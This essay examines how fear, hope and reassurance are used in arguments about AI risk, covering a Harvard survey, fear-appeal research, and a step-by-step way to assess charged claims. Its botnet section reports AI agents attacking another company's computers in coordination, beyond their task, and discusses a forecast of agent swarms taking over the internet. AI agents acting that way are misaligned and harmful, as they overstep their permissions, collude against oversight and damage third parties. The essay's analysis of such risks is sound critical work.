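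Innocenti prefers to look at how a speaker uses fear. In 1788 Patrick Henry urged Virginia's delegates not to ratify the United States Constitution, whose features he called "horribly frightful". He used the fear to ask for more time to deliberate, and he staked his reputation on it, since people could blame him if he had scared them for nothing. He lost the vote. Innocenti thinks appeals like this work because both sides have something to lose, the audience by ignoring a real danger and the speaker by inventing one. That is a good reason to hear a speaker out but not to believe him, since plenty of people have staked their reputations on mistaken fears.

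Walton also distinguished appeals to fear from threats, in which the speaker says he will cause the bad outcome himself unless he gets his way. AI companies are hard to classify because they warn about something they make. A chief executive who said he would release an untested model unless Congress gave him a subsidy would be making a threat. One who says every company should slow down, including his own, is giving a warning, but listeners can fairly ask what his company will do in the meantime.

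Louise Cummings draws on the scientific inquiry into BSE, or "mad cow disease", in British cattle to argue that certain informal fallacies may be useful rules of thumb when evidence is scarce. A family that stopped eating beef because the early reports scared them gave up little, so they didn't need to be sure that beef was dangerous. Pausing a whole industry is a much bigger sacrifice, so it needs better evidence.

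### Persuasion and manipulation

A doctor shows a smoker a scan of the smoker's own damaged lungs, and the smoker is frightened. A clear scan would have relieved him, so his fear depends on the evidence. Another doctor shows a second smoker a much worse scan from a different patient and lets him think it is his own. The second smoker is frightened too, and he may well be right to quit, but he would have been just as frightened whatever the state of his lungs.

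The first doctor persuades her patient, while the second manipulates hers. A speaker persuades by letting people feel what the evidence supports, and manipulates by producing a feeling that doesn't depend on the evidence or by hiding something that would change the feeling. Manipulation can make someone's estimate of the risk more accurate, but only by luck, as a *Terminator* film might for someone who had been too complacent.

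Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, began a 2025 speech about "appropriate fear" with a memory of looking around in the dark as a child. The image could frighten people whether or not AI is dangerous. But Clark (2025) also argued in *Import AI 431* that fear is appropriate because something complicated is happening inside AI systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. He added that his argument did not depend on whether the systems are self-aware. Readers can therefore set the childhood memory aside and check whether researchers really understand so little.

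A reader can test an emotional comparison by replacing it with a milder one. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer opened a widely read essay on AI with a comparison to the pandemic, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that mentioning a disease that killed millions was bound to evoke fear. It agreed with him about how much AI would change, and noted that he had since said he didn't mean to scare anyone. If Shumer only meant to show that huge changes can arrive before most people notice, the spread of smartphones would work almost as well. A reader who finds the essay much less convincing with smartphones as the example was probably responding to fear of the disease.

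A false choice can also be manipulative. Bregman asks readers to choose between experts who call AI a hoax and keep making wrong predictions, and experts who foresee catastrophe and keep making right ones. This leaves out everyone who expects AI to become very powerful but doubts that it will destroy us. Sharp, for one, is sure that some form of self-improving AI will exist soon if it doesn't already. Bregman may not have meant to mislead, but a reader who accepts his two groups will find it hard to reject the hoax theory without also accepting the prediction of catastrophe.

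People can manipulate an audience with calm as well as with fear or anger. A company does this if it describes its testing in a soothing video and leaves out the test that failed.

### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

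*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

This makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle person moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer at all. These are the results for people who already knew something about the subject:

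| Familiarity with the subject | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers didn't move further just because they started lower. The newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken those arguments into account. Or the talk may have frightened the newcomers, while the others had got used to the idea. Both explanations predict the pattern in the table. Kestin and Soares did not measure how afraid anyone was, and they had no comparison group that heard the same arguments in a duller form.

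People also became more confident in their answers, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain the most. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a rousing speech can also make people more confident. Some may have given a higher number because the speaker they had just spent an hour with wanted one, although the survey was anonymous.

The audience was also unusual, since people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so nobody knows whether the talk changed their estimates. Soares, whose talk the study evaluated, was also one of its authors.

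A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of four talks, each combining strong or weak arguments with a moving or flat delivery. If the moving delivery raised estimates of the risk just as much when the arguments were weak, the audience would be responding to something other than the evidence. The researchers should also question everyone again a month later, when the fear would probably have faded but the effect of a good argument might remain.

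### Fear with something to do

Much more is known about frightening health messages. For *Threatening Communication* (2013), Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok found only six experiments that qualified for their combined analysis. Each had separately varied how threatening a message was and how able people felt to deal with the threat, and then measured what people did.

A more threatening message changed behaviour only when people also felt able to act. When they did, someone who got the more threatening message would do more than someone who got the milder one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Making people feel more able to act had a larger effect, about 69% on the same measure, but only when the threat was high. Witte and Allen's earlier review reached a similar conclusion.

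Six studies are not many, and a smoker can throw away his cigarettes, whereas a retired dentist can't do anything comparable about AI. Still, the results suggest that a bare warning of extinction will change little, because it raises the threat and leaves people feeling helpless. A warning is more effective if it comes with an easy remedy, even a useless one, since the experiments measured only whether people acted and not whether they were right to. An advocate who wants signatures may therefore be tempted to imply that a petition will save humanity.

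### A procedure

Someone who has just read an emotional argument about AI could work through these steps:

1. Restate the claim without the charged words.
2. Name what the emotion is a response to.
3. Look for evidence that you haven't already counted.
4. Ask whether you would examine the opposite feeling as closely.
5. Separate how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, who is to blame and what would help.

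The second step can be surprising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that AI labs were "in full panic". Ruth might take this as further evidence of a coming catastrophe, but the first worry it listed was that the public dislikes AI and despises data centres. Someone can panic about that even if they are sure AI is safe.

The third step keeps the reader from counting the same news twice, and the fifth keeps anger at a company from raising their estimate of extinction risk. If nothing remains after the first step, the reader can stop there, because the argument contains no reason for the feeling it produced.

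### A warning: the botnet forecast

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. One of his reasons was an incident that summer in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that a more capable group, no better aligned with what people want, could do far more damage. His forecast is easier to judge in pieces:

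| Amodei's words | A plainer version |
|---|---|
| "it's my worry that" | He takes the possibility seriously but doesn't say how likely it is |
| "in 6–12 months" | Between about March and September 2027 |
| "could be capable of" | The agents might have the ability, whether or not they ever used it |
| "taking over the entire internet" | Controlling a very large share of the computers online |
| "a persistent botnet" | A network of hijacked computers that is hard to get rid of |
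| "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" | An enormous economic loss, well short of extinction |

News reports shortened Amodei's warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported that swarms of agents could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", according to the warning. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, kept both dates in the headline. Neither is wrong, but both omit Amodei's phrase "capable of", so a reader could easily mistake a forecast of what agents will be able to do for a forecast of what they will do.

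If Ruth is frightened by the essay, she should find out which part frightens her. It may be the description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group. Put plainly, the agents pursued a shared goal at the expense of individual agents and attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. That is worrying with or without the word "fanatically". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei had himself criticised people who discussed AI risk in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

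Ruth had known about the Hugging Face attack since the summer, so it shouldn't raise her estimate again. Sharp also thinks safety organisations described it too dramatically. But two other points in the essay may be new to her. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. He also admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. An executive has little to gain from that admission, so it deserves more weight than his adjectives. She would learn even more from a list of the things a botnet would require that today's agents can't yet do.

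The same essay is a good test of whether a reader examines hope as closely as fear. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A sceptic who calls the botnet forecast alarmist for having no probability attached should notice that the disease forecast has none either. The story about his father is moving, and the harm from delay is real, but the story can't show how many more people would die if AI developed more slowly.

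The next task is to estimate a probability, since Amodei doesn't provide one. Suppose Owen thinks there is a 60% chance that agents will have the ability by September 2027. If they do, he thinks there is a 30% chance that some group of them will try to use it, and if they try, a 20% chance that defenders will fail to stop them:

60% × 30% × 20% = 3.6%

These figures are invented, but they show how Owen could think Amodei is probably right about the ability and still consider a takeover unlikely. Sharp's objection that people would intervene applies only to the last figure. If the damage came to $300 billion, a 3.6% chance would be an expected loss of about $11 billion, so some fairly expensive precautions would still be worthwhile.

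Amodei doesn't treat the attack as one company's failure, and he wants every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them. The request is fair, but it is also convenient for his company, which has had incidents of its own. Estimating the chance of a botnet can't settle how much OpenAI was to blame.

Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and asks governments to require the same of its rivals. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments then to seek agreement with authoritarian states. A question of the kind Walton had in mind is whether these measures would work in time. International agreements often take years, and the botnet might be possible by March. Evaluators could start sooner, but they would mainly check what companies were doing.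 Repairing security flaws faster might do more against the botnet, even if Amodei is right that an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the larger dangers.

### A reassurance: the column on AI fear

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Semafor published Albergotti's column under the headline "We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself". Below the headline was a warning that "blindly believing" advocates means missing real risks such as economic or societal destabilisation. Many people will have read only those two lines, and the same steps apply to weighing them.

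Without the charged words, the headline means that AI is dangerous only because people fear it. Albergotti can't mean that, because the next line lists other dangers. The remaining claim is that people who uncritically accept warnings of extinction will overlook more immediate harms.

The headline adapts a line from Franklin Roosevelt's first inaugural address, delivered during the 1933 banking crisis. Fear was a large part of that danger, since a sound bank can fail if enough frightened customers withdraw their money at once, and it becomes safer when they calm down. But an AI system with the wrong goals would be no safer if people stopped worrying about it. A reader who feels reassured may be responding to the memory of Roosevelt, or to the pleasure of not counting themselves among people who believe things blindly.

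There is some evidence on whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, and it mostly suggests that they don't. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't make people less worried about immediate harms. Amodei's essay is also a counterexample, because it lists serious economic disruption alongside the loss of control over AI.

A reader can check whether they are scrutinizing both sides equally by reversing the sentence: blindly believing people who say AI is safe means missing some real risks, like extinction. The reversed sentence is as good as the original. Both are true of anyone who believes things blindly, but neither is evidence about how likely extinction is.

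Separated into parts, the two lines contain very little about extinction and no estimate of its probability. They mention the severity of other harms, put some blame on credulous readers, and imply a remedy of paying more attention to the economy. Martin could follow that advice and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale*, the computer scientist Cal Newport offers reassurance by claiming that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. "Fairy tale" is as charged as "fanatically", but his claim is about AI, and people can debate it with evidence. If he is right, the extinction scenarios that depend on superintelligence fail. The botnet forecast might still hold, because agents could hijack many computers without being superintelligent.

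By contrast, Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, tells readers that the death of humanity "is not coming" and that everyone who sells them that story "is selling you something". He promises "the most magical age in human history". Attacking the motives of people who give warnings can't show that the warnings are false, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to deliver his warning. Messer's promise appeals to hope, and readers should want as much evidence for it as they would for a prediction of the worst age in human history.

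### What advocates and sceptics could do differently

Advocates could attach a probability to each forecast and say in advance what would count against it. If no botnet has appeared by September 2027, people could argue about whether Amodei was wrong, agents had the ability but didn't use it, or companies slowed down in time. He could avoid that argument by naming a test now, such as whether agents can take over a large simulated network and keep control of it for a week. He could also correct news reports that drop his qualifications, even when the shorter version gets more attention.

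Advocates should take particular care with newcomers, who seem to be the easiest to sway. In an hour-long talk, an advocate could present the best case for a low estimate of the risk, as Kestin tried to do at Harvard, and could admit it when the audience can do only a little to help. If a frightening image is the best way to explain something, the advocate should also give the reasoning behind it, so that people can check that reasoning after the fear has faded.

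Sceptics could respond to an advocate's claims instead of their tone. If a warning is vague, proposing a precise version and answering that is more useful than complaining about panic. Sceptics should also say how likely they think extinction is, because someone who calls it a fantasy may mean 5% or one in a billion, and those probabilities justify very different policies.

They could also say what would worry them. Nadia, who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, might write down that she would raise it to 1% if agents passed the network test and their developers couldn't explain why the agents had attacked. If that happens, she can hold herself to what she wrote, even if she feels calm that day.
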